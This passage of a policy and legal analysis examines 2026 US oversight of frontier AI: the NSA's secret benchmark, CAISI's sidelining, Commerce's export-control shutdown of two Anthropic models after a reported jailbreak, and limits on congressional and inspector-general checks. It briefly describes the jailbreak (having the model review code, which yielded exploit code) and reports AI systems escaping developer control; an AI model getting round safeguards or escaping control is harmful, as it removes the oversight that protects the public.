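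His statement sounds less like a testing policy when read alongside National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff quickly. The memorandum also directs the NSA and others to work with industry on securing AI technology, which the Congressional Research Service thinks could include joint testing. The NSA may therefore be testing a model as its evaluator, its customer and an adviser on protecting it from theft.

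These roles can conflict. The NSA has experimentally used a version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to press reports that DiMolfetta cites. An agency that uses models for hacking has a reason to label more of them, because with each label the developer is invited to hand over a model early. It might also want to keep secret any software flaws that a submitted model finds, so that its own hackers can exploit them abroad.

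There is no evidence that the NSA has done either. Its experience of using such models probably also makes it a better judge of them. The order addresses part of the problem by making early access subject to "appropriate" requirements on how the government uses a model. But those requirements belong in the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't check whether they forbid the NSA from taking a model it received for testing and using it in an operation against a foreign network.

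### What happened to CAISI

Before the order, CAISI was the government's main testing centre. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. By May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not using the reviews to block releases.

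The civilian system that preceded the secret NSA benchmark was not transparent either, so critics are wrong to say the benchmark replaced a transparent one. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements covered only some developers and did not provide for public transparency. CAISI also had no published threshold for a dangerous model.

However, CAISI could publish its evaluations and sometimes did. Senator Budd (2026), who asked the White House to let CAISI continue, cited its September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek's models. He valued their warnings to businesses about security flaws in Chinese products. These reports suited a government that wanted to promote American AI, so they are poor evidence of how frank CAISI would have been about an American model. But anyone could read them and dispute the findings.

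On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop issuing such reports. Budd wrote his letter 17 days later. He accepted the NSA's role, praised its "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued, mostly on economic grounds, that published research helps American developers and the private organisations that test their models. His letter brought no visible change, and by August others in Congress were also asking why the reports had stopped. In November CAISI was still not publishing them, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

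CAISI also lost its leaders and some of its independence. In April the administration forced out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within days of his start (Insurance Journal, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly with him. In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Associated Press story about informal reporting to the White House followed in November.

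These accounts come from unnamed officials, and Reuters was repeating another outlet's story. But they are consistent with each other and with how Budd addressed his letter, which went to Cairncross and Kratsios with only a copy to Lutnick. The senator evidently thought the two White House officials could decide whether a Commerce Department office published its research.

People disagree about whether this is bad for CAISI. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI attention and money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI is still a civilian agency, but the White House has taken more control of it, apparently starting before the order gave the NSA anything.

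### How much of this needs to be secret?

Merve Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is one of the order's sharpest critics, but she fairly states the main reason for classifying the benchmark. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she explains that adversaries who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can detect. Another reason is that a model can memorise a test, which is why Scale AI withheld its chemistry questions.

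Both reasons justify keeping the test's contents secret, but they are less convincing for the threshold. The NSA could announce that a model is covered if, say, it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and still keep the test network secret. Publishing a threshold is risky, since a developer might train a model to score just below it, but the European Union accepted the same risk when it put a numerical threshold in its AI Act.

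The case for secrecy is stronger for the list of trusted partners than for the criteria used to choose them. Attackers could use a published list to work out which banks had not yet had a chance to fix their systems. Publishing the criteria would let a bank see whether it qualified without giving attackers that information.

The case for hiding the framework is weakest, because the administration does not say that it contains secrets. Officials may want the freedom to change it quickly, or companies may have asked for confidentiality. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside advice. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, complained on X that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. The secrecy is a problem for the government too, because a small developer can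 hardly volunteer for a review whose terms it has never seen.

Hickok also objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. She overstates her case when she says that nobody can use freedom of information requests, since Protect Democracy did use one. Still, the 132 blacked-out pages suggest that she was nearly right in practice. Congress and GAO have powers that don't depend on the order, but they have to choose to use them.

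### The September accord

The administration added another voluntary arrangement, a safety accord, on 29 September, after AI systems had escaped their developers' control in several incidents. Under the accord, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". By November, the Associated Press noted, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. In early December, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

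Unlike the NSA's review, an audit could give the public an assessment by someone outside government who is free to discuss it. Whether that happens depends on who chooses the auditors and who may read their reports. The companies also had only about four weeks to find auditors. These auditors would examine the developers, so they would not assess whether the NSA had set its threshold sensibly or applied it fairly.

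### A public order and private rules

Trump signed the order openly, after people had argued about it for a month, so it does not fit Huysmans's account of security work as an accumulation of small administrative steps. In early May newspapers reported that he was considering a government review of AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) mentioned a dispute between the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department over who should do the testing. Later that month Trump called off a signing ceremony hours before it was due, because he disliked parts of a draft that gave the government 90 days with each model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI, had reportedly led the opposition, and he publicly welcomed the reduction to 30 days.

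The debate was narrow, though. White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), while an official told reporters that talk of an order was "speculation". The best-known argument was about how long companies might have to wait. Inside government, Commerce and the intelligence agencies argued about who should judge the models, and Congress did not vote on any of it. Citizens could follow the news, but nobody published a draft or asked them for comments.

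The work that followed fits Huysmans's account better. Officials set a threshold, excluded open models, wrote conditions for using submitted models and began choosing partners, all without a public decision that a legislator could have voted against. CAISI fits best of all. Its reports ended and its staff began answering to someone else, but no public document ordered either change, and the public learned of both through the press. The example is awkward for critics of security agencies, however, because CAISI is civilian and the instructions came from the White House. The unpublished framework is awkward for them too, because it is secret by political choice and not because it is classified. Giving the whole programme to a civilian agency under the same White House might not have made the framework public.

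Putting a security agency in charge of the benchmark made the threshold easier to classify. A civilian department could also have kept the test questions secret, but Commerce had published a threshold for comment less than two years earlier. CAISI stopped publishing at about the time of the handover, so the public also lost the most likely source of an informed second opinion.

Critics noticed what was happening, contrary to what the theory of "little security nothings" would predict. The Brennan Center and Hickok published their objections within about two weeks of the signing, and Budd wrote before the month was over. In August Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian body in charge, argued that the work belonged "where it can be seen and questioned". The critics knew whom to criticise and roughly what for, but they could not see the threshold or the framework,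 and nobody who could see them had to answer the critics' questions.

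## How did a security order take two AI models offline in June 2026?

The Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, before the NSA's benchmark was due. It sent an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company without a public rule.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases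 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model's safeguards fail. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a jailbreak for Fable 5, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, could use the models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone that night.

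On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, and to their foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the controls, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

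### What the government and Anthropic say happened

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when it refused. He said the company had put a consumer product ahead of safety, but that the administration wanted the flaw fixed and Fable back on sale quickly (InfoQ, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's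 own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Before the launch, private testers and testers from the US and British governments had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of hacking. Anthropic thought that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

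The two sides agree that somebody got past the safeguards but disagree about what that made possible. By the end of June, Anthropic had tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. This is the most specific published evidence, but it comes from a company with a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's account also changed. Its first statement mentioned only finding vulnerabilities, and a later one acknowledged that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company's view of the threat, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

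The government has not published its evaluation. Kessler told the committee that such assessments were CAISI's job. But Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is unclear which evaluation justified the letter. CAISI could resolve this by publishing its findings, but three days before the letter it was reportedly told to stop publishing them.

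Other parts of the story are also disputed. Sacks says Anthropic refused a request to withdraw the model, but the company's statements of 12 and 30 June do not mention that request. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. Some observers suspected revenge, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a quarrel over military uses of its models. A judge later held that designation illegal (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), while an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a separate case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The suspicion of revenge was reasonable in mid-June,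 when the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, but less so two weeks later, when officials also limited the release of an OpenAI model.

The factual dispute also involves a disagreement about when a model is dangerous enough to control. Hoefer distinguishes between judging a model by what it adds to the tools attackers already have (incremental risk) and judging it only by whether it can do something sensitive (capability). Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence under the incremental-risk test but nearly irrelevant under the capability test. He thinks the capability test is more defensible than its critics admit, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Commerce never said which test it was using, so even someone who accepted all of Anthropic's facts could not tell whether the letter was a mistake.

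### The two legal grounds

Before 2026, Commerce had often sent is-informed letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, requiring licences for sales to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government keeps these letters private and often follows them with a public restriction, so they usually serve to close a gap while officials write the rule. The Anthropic letter was much broader, covering every foreigner in the world, and it was to stay in force until BIS sent another letter.

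Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute. The regulation, section 744.22 of the export rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. It names six countries, including China and Russia, and also covers those on two other lists, such as Iran and North Korea. A hacking model might well interest those services. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry had some basis in the public record, but calls a worldwide restriction on this ground unprecedented. The restriction required a licence even for a Canadian programmer with no link to those services. BIS also reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so the requirement was closer to a ban than the word "licence" suggests.

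The statute, section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, says that the Commerce Secretary shall control "emerging and foundational technologies", including through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That wording sounds like the letter, but it applies to technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several departments. Congress exempted export controls from most of the APA, but it required a notice and comment period as part of this process. When Commerce first used the provision in 2018, it asked the public to help decide which technologies to consider, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*.

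Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was required. Commerce could argue that an interim control is pointless if it has to wait for a long process. That is a fair policy argument, but the sentence's wording doesn't support it. The regulation alone might still support the letter, though only against the countries it names.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

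Both grounds also depend on whether foreigners who use Fable receive an export. Export law covers "deemed exports", which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, if an engineer in Ohio shows controlled technical plans to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

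Anthropic's users never receive anything like those plans. A user types a request, the model runs on the company's servers, and an answer comes back, while the model's weights stay on the servers. The Harvard essay argues that this is not a release, because BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as one. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that BIS told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Those opinions were still on BIS's website when the letter went out.

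Lawyers can defend Commerce's position in two ways. One relies on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Access to a model may therefore eventually transfer much of what makes it valuable, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories use this technique. The Harvard essay replies that if the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it shouldn't make providing access to a model one either.

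Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, based on the model's answers instead of the model itself. Suppose a user in Tehran gets Fable to write a working program for breaking into power stations. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking software is controlled, so that answer could itself be an export. But the letter restricted the two models by name and did not mention particular answers. A ban on all use would then make sense only as a precaution, on the assumption that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, and that assumption depends on the disputed facts.

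Critics of the letter also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote access to technology. The House passed it in January 2026, apparently because members thought the bureau lacked that power. A bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what existing law means, and members may have wanted to remove a doubt. Still, the critics seem to have the better reading of the law as it applies to ordinary users. Foreign employees who handle the weights themselves are a different case, because weights are much more like the engineer's plans. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

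The Berkeley researcher Andrew Reddie observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that open models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Oddly, Commerce's theory therefore places the heaviest burden on companies that keep their models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker.

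### Notice, reasons and appeal

Customers had no warning. Sacks's account implies that Anthropic had some, but only as an informal request. A published export rule could also have taken effect immediately, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, but Commerce would have had to notify two congressional committees beforehand, and the public could have read the text. Ordinary rulemaking would have given companies at least several weeks' notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security has used that process even for restrictions on military and intelligence users. Its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed changes to those restrictions in July 2024 and asked for public comment.

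The government's failure to give reasons is harder to excuse than its failure to give notice, because even an agency that skips public comment in an emergency normally has to explain why. Anthropic had to guess which report had worried the government, and its engineers began fixing the flaw described in the report they had seen. The government could have shared sensitive details with the company in confidence. If it had also stated publicly, even in one sentence, that the jailbreak exposed abilities other models lacked, outside experts could have disputed the claim.

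Under the export rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a person directly harmed by an administrative action can, with some exceptions, appeal to the bureau's under secretary. The appeal must arrive within 45 days and include a full written statement. If the letter counts as such an action, Anthropic or perhaps a customer could have appealed, but the appeal would have gone to Under Secretary Kessler, and the letter came from his superior, Lutnick. Writing a precise statement would also have been hard because the decision came without reasons. Someone challenging a published rule doesn't need to start with the agency's own leadership and can attack the reasons it gave at the time.

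### The lawsuit of 23 June

The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada. It asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said in its complaint that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

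Export law excludes most APA review, so Legion would probably have failed if it had argued that the letter was unreasonable. It argued instead that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Legion also cited a long-standing exception for "informational materials", which stops presidents from using economic sanctions to block things like books and films. The emerging-technology statute has the same exception, so if a court held that a model or its answers were informational materials, Commerce could not control them under that statute.

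No court has decided any of this. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Judges can sometimes hear a dispute after the order has lapsed if the same thing is likely to happen again, but a small software company that has its product back has little reason to keep paying for a lawsuit. Commerce can therefore send another such letter without a court having tested its legal theory.

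### What Congress and customers learned

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They offered to discuss secret material in a classified meeting. The members wrote that they were relying on public accounts and conversations with experts, which suggests the Commerce Department had told them very little. The department must report on its emerging-technology controls to eight congressional committees, but only every 180 days, about ten times as long as the Anthropic restriction lasted.

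A committee questioned Kessler, the responsible official, in July, more than two weeks after the controls had ended. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not needed to approve the letter. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler was requesting an increase in that funding from $122 million to $301 million, so the committee had a real sanction available. In Bovens's terms, the hearing provided information, debate and at least the possibility of consequences, but it came too late to affect the order, and Kessler left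 the main factual questions unanswered.

Customers had even less information. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every tool that might call on either model without anyone noticing, such as a sales program that always uses the newest version. If access came back with the restriction still in place, those companies might have had to check the nationality of their own staff. A published rule would have defined who counted as foreign and what counted as access. Under ordinary rulemaking, customers could also have pointed out beforehand that Anthropic had no means of telling foreigners from Americans, which is why a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown. Nobody has shown that Commerce knew Anthropic couldn't tell them apart.

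### A restriction without an order

OpenAI received no public order, but at the government's request it launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies on the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved each company. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government". It had shown officials the model over the previous month and thought it might have to release it in stages, but had not expected limits this tight. It said such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the tool from people who would use it for defence.

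CAISI then tested the model further while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began. A White House official objected to the term "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted", that companies alone decided when to release their models, and that the June order forbade mandatory licensing.

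The official was right about the order. But about a week later, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, and Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Two weeks before its own launch, OpenAI had seen one of those tools used on a competitor. OpenAI said it cooperated because this was the quickest route to a wide release. It may also have feared a letter, although there is no direct evidence that anyone threatened it with one.

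In some ways OpenAI's customers had less recourse than Anthropic's. Legion had a letter that it could ask a judge to strike down. A hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 in late June would have found it very hard to sue, because on paper a private company had chosen to sell to somebody else first. The hospital had no rule to read and no official to appeal to. The White House would have told members of Congress who wanted to object that there was no decision to discuss.

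### Security law in civilian hands

The civilian bureau that sent the letter had asked the public about its reporting threshold in 2024. In June 2026, by contrast, export law let its officials act overnight and in private, and protected them from most court review.

But the law did not require secrecy. The reporting proposal also rested on a security statute, and the military-intelligence regulation allows BIS to announce a licence requirement in the Federal Register instead of by private notice. Critics who want a civilian agency in charge should therefore care at least as much about which powers it uses and whether it must explain its use of them. More involvement by the security side of government might even have helped. If the Defense Department had reviewed the letter, Commerce would have had to persuade another department that the threat was real, though the public would still have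 been left out.

The shutdown also doesn't resemble the small administrative steps Huysmans describes. It was sudden and widely noticed, and within eleven days newspapers had the letter, legislators had sent questions and a customer had sued. This was mostly because Anthropic announced the order the same night and had too many users to hide it. Is-informed letters about chips fit Huysmans's account much better, because they usually affect one seller and one buyer who both have reasons to keep quiet. If Commerce had sent a similar letter about a model still in testing, the public might not have heard of it for months.

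In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned, without giving details, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials wider early access to its new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and most of it is probably sensible. Hoefer worries that one-off enforcement decisions can together become something like a rule before anyone sets out to write one. The emergency letter lasted 18 days but led to working arrangements with no end date, and neither Congress nor the public had a say in them.

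## Who can check an American security agency that judges AI models?

In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) revealed that the government had been restraining AI developers more than its published order suggested. It reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likened this to a secret regulatory regime, but did not name the models or the legal power that officials had used. In his main example, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and everyone involved kept the matter secret for months.

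VandeHei thought the officials had acted wisely, and perhaps they had. But the public would have known just as little if they had acted foolishly, so any check has to come from people who can see secret work. The test for each overseer is whether it could discover that the NSA had set the threshold for a covered frontier model badly or applied it unevenly.

Uneven application of a threshold is easier to spot than a bad threshold. A threshold is bad if it catches harmless models or misses dangerous ones, and only people who understand hacking can judge that. For uneven application, suppose testers give one company's model a set of hacking tools and three days, but give a rival's equally capable model no tools and an afternoon, and only the first crosses the threshold. An auditor with no hacking experience could find the difference in the test records, but the first company could not, because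 it sees at most its own result. Differences in test conditions matter a great deal with AI. Nguyen warns in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that a model can look unremarkable when tested alone and become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and real networks.

### The committees of Congress

Congress has powers over the NSA that no other overseer can match. The House and the Senate each have an intelligence committee and an armed services committee, which oversees the Defense Department, including the NSA. By law the president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Their members can read classified documents, question officials behind closed doors, issue subpoenas and cut budgets. The Senate also votes on who runs the NSA.

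The Senate intelligence committee used some of them in January 2026, when it questioned Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, the nominee for NSA director, at an open hearing. The published record, the U.S. Senate's *Nomination of Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), includes written questions from before and after the hearing. But Trump gave the NSA's director the power to label AI models four months after the hearing, so senators could not ask how Rudd would use it.

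*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the main deadlines Congress has set for reporting some kinds of secret work. The president normally reports covert actions to both intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances he may at first tell only eight senior members of Congress. The Defense Department must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to capture a particular person. It briefs them on offensive cyber operations only once a quarter, covering all the operations together. Judging a commercial AI model is neither a covert action nor a military operation, so none of these deadlines applies. The general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed may cover it, but the NSA would still decide what is worth mentioning, so members would probably have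 to ask.

Some people want Congress to act as a check. In August, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. After the November elections, Curlee urged the new Congress in *After Good Faith* (2026) to demand answers about what she calls an assault on the intelligence community.

The annual defence and intelligence authorization bills would be the natural place for a new reporting duty, because Congress passes them nearly every year. The defence act that became law in December 2025, six months before Order 14409, required the Defense Department to set up a team to assess the AI models the department uses. That team's job does not include checking how the NSA rates models for everyone else.

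A determined congressional committee could find uneven treatment by having its staff request the scores and test conditions for every model the NSA had tested, and compare them. A bad threshold would be harder to detect. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, notes that Congress has struggled to understand technically complex programmes even when it gains access to them. She adds that members were badly undereducated about AI until at least mid-2023.

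### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are auditors who work inside a department or agency but report to Congress as well as to its head. Staff of the NSA's inspector general can read the agency's records and interview its employees. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), the office carries out audits, evaluations, inspections and investigations, partly to promote the "economy, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the agency's operations. A threshold can be lawful but ineffective, so this remit covers both kinds of mistake. The office could compare how testers treated each company and check whether the director had consulted the officials whom the order names.

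It can't make the director change anything, though. It can recommend a change and tell Congress if he refuses.

An NSA tester who thought the threshold was wrong could also take the complaint to the inspector general, who can pass "urgent" concerns on to the intelligence committees. But the law on such complaints excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". A report that a colleague had falsified a score would clearly qualify, but a complaint that the passing score should be 60 instead of 80 might not.

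The NSA's Office of the Inspector General is still working, and in May 2026 it released an unclassified version of its *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026). But the message in that report came from a deputy, Kevin Gerrity, and the previous report also opened with a message from the deputy. GAO's *Inspector General of the National Security Agency (NSA)*, an entry in its register of vacant posts, lists Gerrity as acting inspector general and shows a nominee on whom the Senate had not acted. An acting inspector general can run audits but is in a weaker position to challenge the agency's director.

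Inspectors general elsewhere have fared worse. Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, and in 2025 his administration withheld money from the council that coordinates their work, according to Newhouse's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026). Eight of those he fired sued, led by Robert Storch, who had been inspector general of the NSA and then of the Defense Department. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law by dismissing them without giving Congress notice and reasons. She declined to reinstate them, partly because Trump could dismiss them again after 30 days by following the proper procedure, CBS News reported. He had already nominated inspectors general for four agencies during the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

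After the ruling, the remaining inspectors general can therefore expect the law to protect them for about a month. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) documents cancelled reports, deleted web pages and mass firings across inspector general offices. *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026) describes inspectors general as caught between the executive branch's priorities and the independence that the law requires of them. Starting an audit that could embarrass the White House would now take more courage, though this does not prove that the NSA's inspector general would avoid auditing the benchmark.

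### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president can't stop an audit by replacing someone inside the agency under review. Unlike most other overseers, it also employs scientists and engineers to assess technology. Order 14409 gives GAO no role, but a committee can ask it for an audit, as Congress did in the 1980s when GAO examined the NSA's arrangements with NIST.

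The Government Accountability Office (GAO) may have difficulty getting the records it needs to check the NSA's work. GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not when the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The NSA could argue that this exception covers its benchmark, since the test questions may show which attacks its own hackers know.

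GAO would probably do better to begin with the three civilian bodies involved in designing the benchmark, the Treasury, CISA and NIST, rather than with the NSA. They should have papers on how officials chose the threshold, and they would find it harder to call those papers foreign intelligence. They may have much less on how the NSA's director then labelled particular models. So GAO, unlike the other overseers, might find it easier to show that the threshold was bad than that the NSA had applied it unevenly.

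GAO has remained willing to criticise. In May 2026 it ruled against the Commerce Department over the AI Diffusion Rule, and in June it reported flaws in how inspectors general are overseen, as Newhouse describes. But GAO can only report its findings, and someone in Congress has to act on them.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the commission on the September 2001 attacks recommended one. It is meant to have five members from both parties, who may read classified files and publish their findings. On 21 January 2025 the White House asked members for their resignations, and Trump dismissed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten when they did not resign. The board thus lost the two members best equipped to judge a technical test, since LeBlanc is a cybersecurity lawyer and Felten is a computer scientist who had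 reviewed Dual_EC_DRBG for NIST.

The board's chair was already due to leave, so only one member, a Republican, remained. The Record reported that the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, although its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton found the dismissals unlawful and ordered the dismissed members reinstated, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). About six weeks later, on 1 July, the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided whether Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold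 by D.C. Cir* (2025).

That decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, came on 29 June 2026. The justices held, six to three, that Congress may not protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal by the president, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. Presidents still face some limits. On the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve official on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case before firing her (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

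The privacy board's former members might argue that their board exercises no executive power, because it advises and reports but cannot give orders. The government's appeal against their reinstatement still seemed undecided in mid-November, when James (2026) argued for the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* and warned that the case could affect other agencies.

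Even a full board might not help much with AI models. By law, it reviews the government's counterterrorism actions and whether they respect privacy and civil liberties. An agency's rating of a commercial model's hacking skill would barely fall within that remit, if at all.

### The courts

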